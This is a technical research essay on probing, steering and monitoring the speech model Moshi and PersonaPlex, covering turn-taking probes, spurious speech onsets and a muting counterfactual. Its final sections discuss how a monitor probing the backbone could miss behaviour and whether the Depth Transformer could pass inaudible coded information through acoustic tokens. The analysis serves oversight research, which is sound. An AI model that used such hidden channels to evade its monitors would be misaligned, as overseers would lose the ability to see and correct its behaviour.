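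Even clear predictions of the user's next token need to be compared with those from a table of which token usually follows which. Such a table would already predict better than chance because consecutive semantic tokens are related. A vowel can last for several frames, and Mimi's encoder is trained to anticipate the next sound.

### Which layers to record

PersonaPlex's results suggest looking for the user's speech in the middle layers and for Moshi's next output in the last ones. Chang and colleagues averaged their scores over layers 12 to 24. Nagano and colleagues gave each block of their gesture network access to a different layer of PersonaPlex. Removing that access made the gestures much less realistic (their distance from real movement rose from 5.6 to 41), so the layers contain information that helps to predict movement. Nagano and colleagues didn't compare layers with one another,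 or hidden states with audio tokens alone.

Researchers have also used sparse autoencoders to examine other speech models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction, or feature, is meant to have a single recognisable meaning. *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a mix of text and audio features in the early and middle layers of a speech synthesiser, mostly audio features in layers 16 to 20, and mostly text features in the final hidden state. The audio features responded to phonemes, laughter, breaths, gender and accent.

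The labels for these features varied in quality. An automatic procedure described each feature and tested whether the description predicted where the feature would be active. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, text features in layer 20 scored 0.921, audio features 0.653 and mixed features 0.558. In a sparse autoencoder trained on Moshi, the features that link sound and text, which are the interesting ones here, will probably be the hardest to label. There seems to be no published sparse autoencoder for Moshi's backbone yet.

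The best layer to probe also depends on how long the property lasts. *AudioSAE* (2026) examined all 12 layers of the speech encoders Whisper and HuBERT. In Whisper, speech features at the level of whole recordings were most common in the middle layers and became rare after layer 6, while those at the level of single frames peaked at layer 7. These encoders don't prepare a reply, so their layer numbers don't carry over to Moshi. But probes for the user's accent and for the current vowel may well be most accurate at different layers.

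A sensible first pass over Moshi would save x_s and every fourth layer from 4 to 28, and use z_s for the end of the network. That takes nine vectors per step, or about 3.3 GB for an hour of conversation. A second pass can save the layers around the one with the highest probe accuracy. The researcher should choose the best layer on one set of conversations and report its accuracy on another, because the highest of nine scores is partly due to chance.

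### Two Moshis in conversation

Riera, Brusco and colleagues (2026) did the most extensive probing of Moshi itself so far in *Synchronization and Turn-Taking in Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models*. They connected two instances of Moshi so that the audio tokens each produced became the other's user tokens, without the sound passing through a loudspeaker, a microphone or Mimi. A recorded prompt started each conversation as a call about a medical appointment, with Moshika as the agent and Moshiko as the client.

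Riera and colleagues varied three things:

- **Noise.** In each frame, the software replaced tokens at random with a set probability. At a probability of 0.7, the speech was unintelligible. There were four levels, including none.
- **Training.** Each side was either the released model or a fine-tuned version, which makes four pairings.
- **Readiness to speak.** Subtracting a constant from the PAD logits made a model speak sooner and more often. There were three levels, including none.

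They generated 2,880 conversations of 100 seconds each, or 80 hours in total, with 20 random seeds per condition. The total fits 4 noise levels × 4 pairings × 9 combinations of PAD settings × 20 seeds, with each model's PAD setting chosen separately. They saved the output of the backbone's final layer at every frame, which takes about 59 GB for both models together.

#### How similar the two models' states are

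Riera and colleagues first measured how closely the states of the two models matched, using linear centered kernel alignment (CKA). Let X contain one model's states, one row per frame, and Y the other's, with the mean of every column subtracted. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. Rotating either model's states leaves it unchanged, so the two models don't have to use the same directions for the same information. (The paper gives the shapes of X and Y the other way round, with frames as columns, but the formula has this property only when frames are rows.)

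Riera and colleagues then shifted one model's states in time and recalculated CKA. Without noise, CKA peaked near zero lag at about 0.5 on average, and at up to 0.8 in single conversations. The peak spanned roughly two seconds on either side. At long lags, CKA levelled off at about 0.25 without noise and below 0.1 with strong noise. CKA also fell when the PAD setting made the models speak earlier, and it was lower for two released models than for pairings that included a fine-tuned one. They compare this to neural coupling, the alignment that brain scans show between a speaker and a listener who understand each other.

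CKA can be high for unrelated data when there are fewer frames than dimensions. A 100-second conversation has 1,250 frames and 4,096 dimensions, and the expected CKA for random noise of that shape is 4,096 / (4,096 + 1,250), or about 0.77. Real hidden states vary in far fewer directions, and CKA was below 0.1 under strong noise, so this effect is small here.

The inputs are a more serious problem for the comparison with brains. Without noise, both backbones receive the same 16 audio tokens at every step, with the roles of speaker and user exchanged. Two related networks with the same input will have similar states whether or not either represents the meaning of the speech. Noise makes the inputs differ, so it would lower CKA in either case. Computing CKA on the summed inputs x_s would show how much of the 0.5 comes from the tokens alone, but Riera and colleagues do not report this baseline.

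#### Predicting the end of a turn

In their second experiment, Riera and colleagues tested whether the states contain information about what will happen next in the conversation. They divided the speech into stretches separated by at least 80 milliseconds of silence and trained probes for two tasks. The first task was to detect at every frame whether a stretch was ending. The second was to predict at the end of a stretch whether the same speaker would continue or the other would take over. For example, if the agent says "You're booked for nine", pauses, adds "Is that all right?" and gets a reply, the same speaker continues after the first stretch and the other takes over after the second. They left out pauses longer than a second and overlaps longer than 240 milliseconds.

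Each probe received states from a fixed time before the event, between 0 and 1,920 milliseconds (24 frames). Some probes used a model's states to predict its own turns (the speaker's side), and others used them to predict its partner's turns (the listener's side). The score was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 at chance.

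The probes predicted both kinds of event ahead of time, from both sides. They did better without noise at every delay. Fine-tuning made little difference. Accuracy fell more slowly with delay for predicting who would speak next than for predicting the end of a stretch of speech, which makes sense if the decision to hand over forms before the decision about exactly when to stop.

The scores stayed above chance in both tasks, even at the longest delays. Riera and colleagues consider these scores too optimistic. All of the dialogues were short and began from the same prompt, so a probe could score above chance by learning when turns usually end in such dialogues, while making little use of the hidden states.

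Each probe was an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory from frame to frame, with 64 memory units. An LSTM can track the time since the call began or since the last pause, which a linear probe on a single state can't do. Each probe had about 1.07 million trainable parameters and was trained on 32 conversations (40,000 frames) and tested on 8. A high score shows that the sequence of states contains enough information to predict turns, but some of the computation may happen in the probe.

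The experiment also covers only one layer. The last layers of PersonaPlex mainly prepare the model's output, so if Moshi is similar, its middle layers may predict the user's turns better than the states that Riera and colleagues used. They list comparing layers and studying conversations with people as next steps.

### Controls for a probe on the backbone

Shuffling the labels is the standard check, and Riera and colleagues used it. However, shuffling the labels of single frames destroys every regularity in their timing, so a probe that has learned only the typical rhythm of a conversation will still beat the shuffled version. A stricter method swaps whole label sequences between conversations, which preserves the typical rhythm but breaks the link between a conversation's labels and its own hidden states. If a probe scores 0.70 with the correct labels and 0.65 with swapped ones, most of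 its success comes from timing that all the conversations share. A probe that receives only the time since the start of the conversation provides a similar comparison.

Training and test data should come from different conversations, because neighbouring frames are so alike that a random split of frames puts near-copies of the training examples in the test set. For the same reason, a thousand frames from one conversation are much weaker evidence than a thousand from a hundred conversations, so error bars should count each conversation as one sample.

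The test set should also use voices that are not in the probe's training set. This is easy on the user's side, which can be any recording. For Moshi's side, Kyutai has released only two voices, one male and one female, both of which it generated artificially. Each voice has its own checkpoint, so if a probe works on Moshika but fails on Moshiko, it may have learned the voice, or the two models may represent the property in different directions.

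The token-only baseline described earlier is still necessary, and it must be recurrent if the probe is. For Riera and colleagues' second task, this means training the same LSTM on x_s or on embeddings of the raw tokens.

Padding needs its own check, because many properties go together with it. When Moshi finishes speaking, its text usually stops before its sound does, so a state that makes PAD very likely is already a warning that the speech will soon end. A probe can use this without detecting any plan to hand over the turn. Three tests help to separate the two:

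- Train a small probe on the probabilities of PAD and EPAD and the number of frames since the last word. If it does as well as the probe on the hidden states, the hidden states have added nothing that matters for the task.
- Report the accuracy separately for frames in which Moshi speaks and frames in which it is silent. A probe that only distinguishes speaking from silence will fall to chance within each group.
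- Remove from z_s its components along the text head's rows for PAD and EPAD, and retrain the probe. This is less conclusive for earlier layers, which may represent the same decision in other directions.

Riera and colleagues' results suggest that padding may matter. When they lowered the PAD logits, the score for predicting the end of a model's own speech fell. The logits are lowered after z_s is computed, which affects what Moshi does without changing the state that led to it, so the state predicts the outcome less well. The score for predicting whether the partner would continue also fell, which is harder to explain this way. Conversations with altered timing may simply be less predictable.

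### Steering Moshi at layer 23

Probes and lenses can't establish whether Moshi uses the information they detect. Chang and colleagues also changed the backbone's states during a conversation. They had noticed that PersonaPlex was slow to attend to a user who interrupted it, a delay they call state inertia. When the user began to speak during a reply, perception affinity took 7 to 8 steps (about 0.6 seconds) to recover, but it rose almost at once if PersonaPlex was silent when the user began. Generation affinity stayed high for about 20 steps (1.6 seconds) after an interruption, compared with about 5 steps without one.

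To test its consequences, they wrote 100 short statements that put the important word first, such as "Banana is a red fruit, right?" Half were true. The user said each statement either while the model was silent or while it was in the middle of a long answer to another question. GPT-4.1-mini judged from a transcript whether the model's reply was correct and whether it included the statement's first word.

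They then computed a "perception vector", the average hidden state at steps with high perception affinity minus the average at steps with high generation affinity. These steps came from separate conversations. When the interruption began, they added 5.5 times this vector to the output of layer 23, then two thirds and one third of that amount at the next two steps.

| Model | Measure | No interruption | Interruption | Interruption with steering |
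|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex | Correct reply | 49% | 28% | 45% |
| PersonaPlex | First word named | 74% | 40% | 72% |
| Moshi | Correct reply | 43% | 22% | 34% |
| Moshi | First word named | 67% | 29% | 64% |
| Raon-SpeechChat | Correct reply | 10% | 3% | 17% |
| Raon-SpeechChat | First word named | 29% | 16% | 24% |

(Raon-SpeechChat is a full-duplex model from the Korean company Krafton. Its steering used layer 26 and a smaller multiple.)

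The first-word measure is the more informative of the two. A model that agreed with every statement would be right about half the time, so we can infer little about comprehension from a score of 43%. Moshi's rise from 29% to 64% in naming the first word is large compared with the standard error of 5 points. Its gain in correct replies, from 22% to 34%, is about twice the combined standard error.

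Moshi's result is also more convincing than PersonaPlex's. Chang and colleagues chose layer 23 and the factor of 5.5 by testing many combinations on PersonaPlex with the same benchmark, which favours the winning combination. They then applied the same settings to Moshi.

The change lasts only three steps, but its effects can persist because later steps can attend to the altered states in layers 24 to 32. Chang and colleagues found that after steering, later steps paid more attention to the beginning of the interruption, close to the level without any interruption. Steering left Moshi's score on a more ordinary interruption test about the same (3.45 out of 5 before and 3.36 after). Users in that test often begin with a phrase such as "hold on", which gives the model time to adjust.

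It is less clear what the perception vector represents. The two groups of steps used to compute it differ in more than attention to the user, since Moshi was mostly silent in one and mostly speaking in the other. The groups form separate clusters at nearly every depth, but the difference between speech and silence would also separate them, because the tokens already differ at the input. The vector may therefore make the backbone stop talking, and Moshi may hear the user better as a result. To help decide between these explanations, the vector could be compared with one of the same length in a random direction, and with one built only from the difference between silence and speech, using frames in which the user says nothing.

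## Testing what the model takes from the user's audio

None of these methods establishes whose speech a signal came from. A probe that finds the topic of a conversation in layer 20 may be detecting the user's words or Moshi's own, because both voices share one summed input. The user's side is also harder to study, since it has no text stream and the software takes its tokens from the microphone instead of sampling them. In the experiments by Riera and colleagues, two copies of Moshi reacted to each other and both streams varied together, so even the listener-side probes could have used traces of the listener's own speech.

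The remedy is to change the user's tokens, keep Moshi's own tokens fixed, and see what else changes.

### Changing one stream at a time

Let h(u, m) be the hidden state at a given layer and step when the user's tokens so far are u and Moshi's text and audio tokens are m. With teacher forcing, a researcher can set both. Suppose u₁ is a question about Paris, u₂ is the same question about Rome, and m is a stretch of recorded silence from Moshi. Any difference between h(u₁, m) and h(u₂, m) must come from the user's stream, because m is the same in both.

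A second set of Moshi tokens shows whether a layer combines the two voices:

[h(u₁, m₁) − h(u₂, m₁)] − [h(u₁, m₂) − h(u₂, m₂)]

This is zero at the summed input x_s, because x_s is just the sum of the embeddings. If it is clearly above rounding error in a later layer, the effect of the user's words in that layer depends on what Moshi was saying.

Some problems can spoil the comparison. Moshi's saved reply to the Paris question probably contains "Paris", so it is best to compare the steps before the reply begins, when Moshi would naturally be nearly silent in both runs. Mimi's tokens also depend on earlier sound, so changing one word in the recording can change the tokens of the words after it. To keep the rest of the user's stream identical, a researcher has to swap the tokens instead of editing the recording. If the microphone picks up Moshi's voice from a loudspeaker, the user's tokens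 will contain Moshi's words too. Feeding in a recorded file avoids this.

Information is easier to trace to its source when only one stream could contain it. Chang and colleagues found "why" and "how" in PersonaPlex's middle layers just after the user said "explain", while the model was silent, so the user's audio is the only plausible source. The user's identity could also come only from the user's audio, because Moshi's own voice stays the same. *Privacy-Preserving End-to-End Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models* (2026) treats Moshi's hidden states as a place to probe for the user's identity, since they persist throughout the user's speech.

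### Five minutes of silence

Nishi (2026), in *Causal Analysis and Mitigation of Spurious Onsets in Full-Duplex Speech LLMs*, tested the extreme case of a silent user stream, running 40 trials each on Moshi and PersonaPlex. In each trial, the model first gave a greeting and answered a recorded request for a one-sentence joke. Nishi then reset the random seed and fed in 3,750 frames of digital zeros, or five minutes of silence.

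Nishi recorded 40 replies from each model and measured the longest stretch without a word, to avoid counting a pause within the joke as the end of the reply. The longest stretch was 231 frames (18.5 seconds) for Moshi and 13 frames (about one second) for PersonaPlex. Nishi counted a word as a new onset only if it came after a gap longer than that model's longest stretch. The different cut-offs make the two models hard to compare, because an utterance after ten seconds of silence counts as a new onset for PersonaPlex but not for Moshi.

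Moshi began speaking in 12 of the 40 continuations (30%, 95% CI 16.6–46.5%) and PersonaPlex in 11 (27.5%, 95% CI 14.6–43.9%). They began between 27 and 268 seconds into the silence, with medians of 162 seconds for Moshi and 170 for PersonaPlex. The user's audio contained no events, so none of this speech can be a response to a new sound.

Nishi considered two explanations. Each frame might carry a tiny chance of starting a word, which adds up over thousands of frames. Or the model's own silent output, which it takes back in as input, might gradually change its state until speech becomes almost certain. To distinguish them, Nishi computed the total probability of all word tokens at each frame, w_t, and the chance of at least one word before frame T:

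C(T) = 1 − (1 − w₁)(1 − w₂) … (1 − w_{T−1})

A steady w_t of 1 in 10,000 would give a 31% chance of speech over 3,750 frames, close to Moshi's actual rate. At all 23 onsets, w_t was far lower than that on the frame before, at most 3.46 × 10⁻¹⁰, and rose to at least 0.960 on the onset frame, while C never exceeded 3.40 × 10⁻⁷. Nishi concludes that the model's own output causes an abrupt jump, and that cutting off unlikely tokens during sampling can't prevent it.

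### What a one-frame jump reveals

The jump in w_t is weaker evidence than it looks, because the format of Moshi's training text would produce one anyway. EPAD comes before every word that follows a pause in that text, so a well-trained model should give words a probability near zero after PAD and near one after EPAD. Nishi's w_t leaves out the padding and control tokens, which presumably include EPAD, and the paper doesn't report EPAD probabilities. If Moshi sampled EPAD on the frame before each onset, the choice to speak came before the jump in w_t, and the jump only reflects that sample.

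This is an inference from the training format, but it affects the conclusion. A steady 1-in-10,000 chance of drawing EPAD would produce the same pattern in w_t, so the explanation Nishi rejects would still be possible. Logging the probability of EPAD in the same runs would settle the question.

Nishi also points out that there were fewer early onsets than expected if the chance of onset were the same in every frame. However, a constant chance would put the median onset at about 137 seconds for both models, and with only 11 or 12 onsets per model, the observed median can easily differ from that by 40 seconds through luck.

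Someone monitoring Moshi can't predict an onset from the text head's word probabilities, even one frame ahead, but might be able to from the EPAD probability. The hidden states have not been tested for this. One could train a probe to distinguish states 1, 5 and 25 frames before an onset from states in continuations that were still silent after the same amount of time. If the probe succeeds several seconds ahead, the change builds up in the backbone before it reaches the text head.

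It is also unclear which part of Moshi's silent output carries the change. All the continuations received the same user audio, so the tokens Moshi sampled must account for why some ended in speech and others stayed silent. Its text was almost entirely PAD. Its audio tokens vary because, as Défossez and colleagues describe it, Moshi's silence is a near-silent waveform with no fixed value. The audio tokens therefore most likely carry any gradual change, though this too is an inference. The silence also grows longer in every run, and after four minutes the joke and the request for it drop out of the backbone's attention range.

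Swapping audio tokens between runs would help separate these possibilities. A researcher could take a run that ended in speech, force its text to PAD, and record the EPAD probability at each frame. They would then replace Moshi's audio tokens with those from a run that stayed silent. If the probability no longer rises, Moshi's audio tokens caused the earlier rise.

### The muting counterfactual

Speech that answers the user also begins with a jump in w_t, so the jump can't distinguish a reply from spurious speech. Nishi's solution is to check whether the model would have said much the same thing if the user's request had been silent:

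1. Save the model's full state at the frame just before the request.
2. Continue from that state with the real audio, and let the model generate text and audio as usual.
3. Continue from the same state a second time, with silence in place of the request. Force the text tokens to match those of the original run, but let the model generate its own audio.
4. When the original run is about to start a word, compare the next-token probabilities of the two runs.
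5. If they are nearly the same, block the word. Otherwise let it through.

The comparison uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With p for the probabilities after the real request, q for those after the muted one, and m = (p + q)/2 for their average,

D = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With natural logarithms, D ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 0.69 for distributions with no token in common. Because D compares both distributions with their average, it stays finite when one of them gives a token a probability of zero.

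As an example, suppose there are only two possible words. After the real request, "Why" has a probability of 0.9 and "Hello" has 0.1. After the muted request, they have 0.2 and 0.8. The average is (0.55, 0.45), so

KL(p ‖ m) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.55) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.45) ≈ 0.293

KL(q ‖ m) = 0.2 ln(0.2/0.55) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.45) ≈ 0.258

and D is about 0.275. If muting had only moved the probabilities to 0.85 and 0.15, D would be about 0.003, and a threshold of 0.05, say, would block the word.

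Nishi ran 500 conversations per model, this time with faint microphone noise instead of digital zeros. Nishi chose thresholds on 100 of them and tested on the other 400. The percentages below are one-sided 95% lower bounds. At the balanced threshold, the underlying counts were no missed spurious onsets for either model, one lost reply for Moshi and no lost replies for PersonaPlex.

| Model | Spurious onsets tested | Blocked | Replies kept, balanced threshold | Replies kept, aggressive threshold |
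|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | 225 | 98.68% | 98.82% | 96.42% |
| PersonaPlex | 95 | 96.90% | 99.25% | 97.73% |

On a workstation graphics card, 95% of the comparisons took less than 46 milliseconds for Moshi and 61 for PersonaPlex, so the method can run during a live conversation.

The separation is impressive, but the test was easy. The replies came right after the request and the spurious onsets came during the long silence that followed, so a simple timer might have separated them just as well. Nishi fairly argues that a timer would cut off a model that pauses before finishing its answer, but the test contained no such cases. It also used only one spoken request and noise from one microphone, about 77 decibels quieter than the speech. Nishi adds that the method could fail if a user says "Speak in ten seconds; ignore me until then" and goes on talking. Muting only the latest speech leaves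 the instruction in place, so the software could block the delayed reply.

The noise was faint but may have affected the results. If the test counts at most one spurious onset per conversation, as it seems to, Moshi spoke unprompted in 56% of conversations with the noise and 30% with digital zeros. PersonaPlex's rate was slightly lower with the noise, at 24% compared with 27.5%. A low D therefore means the request made little difference to the next word, but the rest of the user's stream may still have contributed.

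The runs share their text history but not Moshi's audio tokens, so part of D may come from differences in Moshi's own sound. Forcing the audio tokens to match as well would isolate the direct effect of the user's stream. Forcing the text also copies any EPAD into the muted run, so both runs would predict a word on the next frame. D would then measure whether the request affects which word comes next, not whether Moshi speaks at all. Comparing the two runs' EPAD probabilities one frame earlier would test whether the request affects Moshi's decision to speak.

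### Changing only what the user says

Muting removes everything about the request at once, including its meaning, its sound and its timing. Peng, Nuchged and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed*, made a finer change. They wrote 40 monologues on everyday topics and made ten versions of each that differ only in one utterance, which might be neutral, a question to the model, a false claim or an announcement of something dangerous. They shortened every pause to at most 0.12 seconds, and the user kept talking afterwards, so that silence wouldn't invite a reply. (In the silence version, they inserted a pause of 1.5 seconds on purpose.)

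The researchers counted how often the model started an utterance of at least four words within four seconds. They also averaged the word probability, 1 − P(PAD) − P(EPAD), over the first two seconds and compared this average with the one for the neutral version.

| Utterance | Moshi starts speaking | PersonaPlex starts speaking | Change in word probability, Moshi | Change in word probability, PersonaPlex |
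|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 7% | 10% | – | – |
| Question to the model | 15% | 34% | +0.13 | +0.07 |
| False claim | 8% | 7% | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Neutral, then silence | 12% | 83% | +0.06 | +0.30 |

Rhetorical questions raised Moshi's rate only to 10% and left PersonaPlex's unchanged. So the question form alone has little effect. The backbone must also extract some information about whether the user is addressing the model. Moshi's own tokens varied freely in this experiment. The results are averages over many random seeds and can't be traced to particular hidden states.

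False claims had little effect even when Peng and colleagues gave the models ten seconds of silence to reply. Only 14% of Moshi's replies to a false claim challenged it, and 4% of its replies to a hazard contained a warning. Kyutai trained Moshi to correct false questions, such as "Is the Eiffel Tower in Beijing?", but in the vast majority of its other training dialogues the right answer was positive. Moshi may also treat a false statement differently from a false question.

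Peng and colleagues leave open whether the models miss the error or detect it and stay silent. To investigate this, a researcher could play Moshi true and false claims with the same wording and supposed authority, force the same silence into Moshi's own rows, and train a probe on the hidden states to distinguish the true claims from the false ones. This needs new recordings because the study's neutral utterances are not matched true claims. Matched recordings would also be needed to interpret the study's one exception. When 1.5 seconds of silence followed the utterance, Moshi spoke after 21% of false claims and 21% of hazards, compared with 12% of neutral utterances. Moshi may have responded to the error or the danger, or to some other difference in the wording.

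### Scoring the user's speech without text

After instruction tuning, Défossez and colleagues repeated the word and story tests described earlier, along with a similar test of grammar. They scored each recording by summing the log-probabilities of its audio tokens, weighted as in training, and dividing by the length. Once the model had learned to handle two streams, they scored only the user's stream, because it has no text.

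| Test (chance is 50%) | After single-stream training | After instruction tuning | After instruction tuning, synthetic voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real or invented word (sWUGGY) | 72.6% | 63.0% | 60.9% |
| Correct or incorrect grammar (sBLIMP) | 58.8% | 55.2% | 54.6% |
| Fitting or unrelated story ending (sTopic-StoryCloze) | 83.0% | 83.6% | 82.5% |
| Fitting or subtly incoherent ending (sStoryCloze) | 60.8% | 62.7% | 60.9% |

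The last column should be closest to the released models, whose voices are also synthetic. Word recognition's margin over chance fell by about half, while the story scores barely changed.

Défossez and colleagues suspect that the drop comes from training data of varying quality and from the way they degraded the user's audio during instruction tuning, to prepare Moshi for real rooms and microphones:

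- Half of the time, they changed the volume by between −24 and +15 decibels.
- In 30% of cases, they added background noise, from 30 decibels quieter than the speech to 6 decibels louder, with silent gaps of up to 30 seconds.
- In another 30%, they added reverberation and an echo of Moshi's own voice, at up to a fifth of its amplitude and 100 to 500 milliseconds late.

This is plausible, because "oxidation" and the invented "accidation" differ in only a few sounds, which noise can easily mask, whereas the topic of a story is spread over many words. But they didn't train a version without the noise for comparison, and the number of streams and the acoustic delay, among other things, also changed between the first two columns. They also saw no loss of vocabulary or intelligibility in Moshi's own speech, so they doubt how much can be learned about a dialogue model from the word test.

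The story scores are good evidence that the context vector, z_s, contains linguistic content from the user's audio. If the model assigns a higher probability to a fitting ending than to an unrelated one, the information about the beginning of the story must have come through z_s, because it is the Depth Transformer's only link to earlier steps. The content appears to be coarse, since the model barely beat chance when the wrong ending was on the right topic. Moshi's correct answers to spoken questions are further evidence that z_s contains linguistic content, because those questions also enter only as audio tokens.

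With further training, the backbone can extract the user's exact words. When Shih and colleagues trained Moshi to transcribe the user, increasing the delay from two frames to six improved the transcripts. Accuracy on most of the reasoning tasks levelled off after four frames, or 320 milliseconds. A probe for the user's words in the original Moshi may therefore work better a few frames after a word ends than right when it ends.

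The likelihood tests can't be repeated on the user's stream because the released Moshi has no output layers for the user's codebooks. A researcher could train a new linear layer on z_s to predict the user's next semantic token, with the rest of the network frozen, and use it to score the same pairs of recordings. Leaving out the acoustic tokens should make little difference, since the semantic token had most of the weight in the original score.

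## Whether the Depth Transformer hides computation

The story scores were evidence about z_s because z_s is the Depth Transformer's only link to earlier steps. That also limits how much a probe on the backbone can miss. But the Depth Transformer is itself a neural network, and it runs after the last point that such a probe can reach. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on z_s to predict when Moshi is about to sound contemptuous, and the probe misses a case. Either z_s contained the information in a form that the probe couldn't read, or the contemptuous tone first arose in the Depth Transformer.

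### Everything from the past passes through z_s

Let H be all the earlier columns, V(0) to V(s−1), and T the nine tokens that Moshi chooses at step s. Let D be all the hidden states of the Depth Transformer during that step, and R the random numbers that the software uses to draw the tokens. With the weights fixed, the computation runs as follows:

1. z_s is a function of H.
2. The text token is a function of z_s and R.
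3. Each Depth Transformer state is a function of z_s and the tokens already chosen.
4. Each audio token is a function of such a state and R.

Substituting each line into the next makes D and T functions of z_s and R alone. R is independent of the conversation, so for anyone who knows z_s, D and T add no information about H:

I(H; D, T | z_s) = 0

For any property Y of the conversation so far, the data-processing inequality then gives

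I(Y; D, T) ≤ I(Y; z_s)

Y could be the city the user named, or a fact outside the tokens, such as the user's age, which can reach Moshi only through H. No probe on the Depth Transformer, however large, can extract more information about Y than z_s contains.

The Depth Transformer's training function in *Adding LoRA support (#249)* receives the whole grid of tokens, including the user's rows, but with eight generated codebooks, its loop over the rows stops before it reaches the user's.

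The argument has two conditions. The first is that Moshi itself sampled the tokens in its rows. If a researcher uses teacher forcing to put a human recording there instead, the tokens may contain information about the speaker that z_s lacks. A probe on the Depth Transformer could then beat a probe on z_s just because the Depth Transformer received those tokens as input. Replaying tokens that the same weights generated avoids this problem.

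The other condition is that the model generates only its own eight codebooks. If it generates sixteen, as PersonaPlex appears to, the loop continues into the user's codebooks. From the second of these onwards, training feeds in the user's real tokens from the current column, which z_s doesn't cover. These positions come after Moshi's own eight tokens, so they can't affect the model's speech in that frame.

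The Depth Transformer also can't carry anything from one frame to the next by itself, because its hidden states are discarded after each frame. If a user asked Moshi ten seconds ago to talk like a pirate, the Depth Transformer has produced pirate-like sound in each of the 125 frames since then, with no stored state from the request or the previous frame. The backbone may have carried the request forward, or it may infer the style from Moshi's own recent tokens. Either way, z_s has to supply the style again every 80 milliseconds. The same applies to contempt that lasts longer than one frame.

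Constant features are an exception, because the weights can store them. Défossez and colleagues generated 100 hours of conversation and compared each stretch of Moshi's speech with an earlier sample of each speaker. Moshi's speech was closer to its own sample in 98.7% of cases. Kyutai fine-tuned the model on a single voice, so the Depth Transformer may produce that voice with little help from z_s. But a probe has nothing to detect in a feature that never changes, because it carries no information about the conversation.

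### What returns to the backbone

The eight audio tokens return at most 88 bits per frame to the backbone. The text token can carry about 15 more, but Moshi samples it before the Depth Transformer starts. In each frame, the Depth Transformer's layers output 6 × 8 × 1,024 = 49,152 numbers, none of which reach the backbone.

Much of the 88 bits is predictable. Défossez and colleagues measured an average perplexity of 36.8 over the semantic and acoustic tokens for a model without the text stream. Perplexity is the number of equally likely options that would be as hard to guess between, so this corresponds to at most log₂ 36.8 ≈ 5.2 bits a token, or 42 bits a frame. Roughly half of the capacity is therefore still uncertain after the model has taken z_s and the earlier tokens into account. The released Moshi speaks with one voice and usually runs at a temperature below 1, so its figure is probably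 lower.

All of these tokens enter the backbone at the next step, where a researcher can record them but may not understand everything they encode. Different combinations of acoustic tokens can sound alike, so the Depth Transformer could in principle choose among them to pass the backbone a code that nobody would hear.

Saving the audio instead of the tokens would lose most of such a code. While testing watermarks, Défossez and colleagues decoded generated tokens into a waveform and encoded it again with Mimi. The semantic token was unchanged 77% of the time, compared with 55% for the token from codebook 2 and 26% for the one from codebook 7. A complete record of what the Depth Transformer passed on therefore has to include the tokens themselves.

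The acoustic delay gives a monitor some extra time to check a frame's semantic token, but not its acoustic tokens. The backbone processes the semantic token of frame 50 at the start of step 51, before Moshi has drawn that frame's acoustic tokens. Software could therefore compute z₅₁, apply a probe and block frame 50 before anyone hears it. The acoustic tokens drawn in step 51 immediately complete the frame, so the user can hear a choice of pitch or loudness before the backbone has processed those tokens.

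### What a probe on z_s can miss

Random draws are the simplest case. Suppose a user asks a yes-or-no question, and Moshi starts the sound of its answer one frame before the text, as sometimes happens in its training data, so the text token is still PAD. Given z_s, the first sound of "yes" has a probability of 60% and that of "no" 40%. The draw of the semantic token then determines the answer. Even a perfect probe on z_s will be right only 60% of the time, because the answer had not been chosen when the backbone finished. One step later, the token is part of the backbone's input, and a probe on the next context vector may read the answer.

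If the text head has already sampled "yes", the Depth Transformer determines only how the word sounds, unless it departs from the text. How often it determines which word is spoken is an empirical question.

A probe can also miss something that z_s fully determines. Suppose z_s contains two features, x₁ and x₂, each either +1 or −1, and Moshi's pitch rises when they differ. The pitch then depends on the product x₁x₂. If all four combinations are equally common, a logistic regression on x₁ and x₂ predicts the pitch no better than chance. The Depth Transformer can compute the product easily, because a gated feed-forward block multiplies numbers it computes from the same input.

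All the information about the past here still passes through z_s, and the Depth Transformer only makes it easier to read. A probe with one hidden layer would also find the product, and the Depth Transformer can even serve as the probe itself. A linear probe on z_s cannot recover the Depth Transformer's computation. However, a researcher who has the weights and saves z_s and the nine tokens of a step, about 8.2 kB in total, can rerun the Depth Transformer and reproduce all its hidden states apart from rounding.

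Training makes this more likely for sound than for words. The text head is a single linear layer, so training had to put information about the next text token into a form that a linear layer can use. The audio losses don't require a linear form, because six nonlinear layers are between z_s and the audio logits. A linear probe on z_s is therefore most likely to underestimate what Moshi has computed about pitch, tone and the exact speech sound.

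### Six layers or forty-eight

The complexity of a computation depends partly on how many layers it can use in sequence, which is known as serial depth. The Depth Transformer runs six layers for each codebook. The fourth layer for codebook 5 can attend to codebooks 1 to 5, but it reads the outputs of their third layers. Information therefore moves up a layer whenever it moves to another codebook, so every path through the hidden states reaches the logits within six layers, however many codebooks it crosses.

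A computation longer than six layers has to pass through a token. The software samples an entry from the codebook and feeds its embedding into the first layer for the next codebook. The eight codebooks together take 48 layers in sequence, interrupted by seven tokens of 11 bits each.

| Route | Layers in sequence | Audio tokens on the way |
|---|---|---|
| z_s to any one audio token, through hidden states only | 6 | 0 |
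| z_s to the last audio token, through every token before it | 48 | 7 |
| Previous column to the semantic token | 38 | 0 |
| Previous column to the last audio token, through every token before it | 80 | 7 |

Eleven bits can hold a small intermediate result, such as a number up to 2,047. But the token also has to encode the right sound. If the network chose an entry to store a number instead, the error would usually be audible, or would at least raise the training loss. Randomly sampling the token also adds noise, unless the network gives one entry nearly all of the probability.

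The training method is a stronger reason to doubt that the Depth Transformer uses tokens in this way. The training function takes recorded tokens as input and returns logits, so the network learned to predict codebook 3 with the recorded codebook 2 token as input, whatever it had predicted itself. Its own choice for codebook 2 could not make codebook 3 easier to predict during training, so training could not reward it for choosing tokens that store an intermediate result or carry a code to the backbone.

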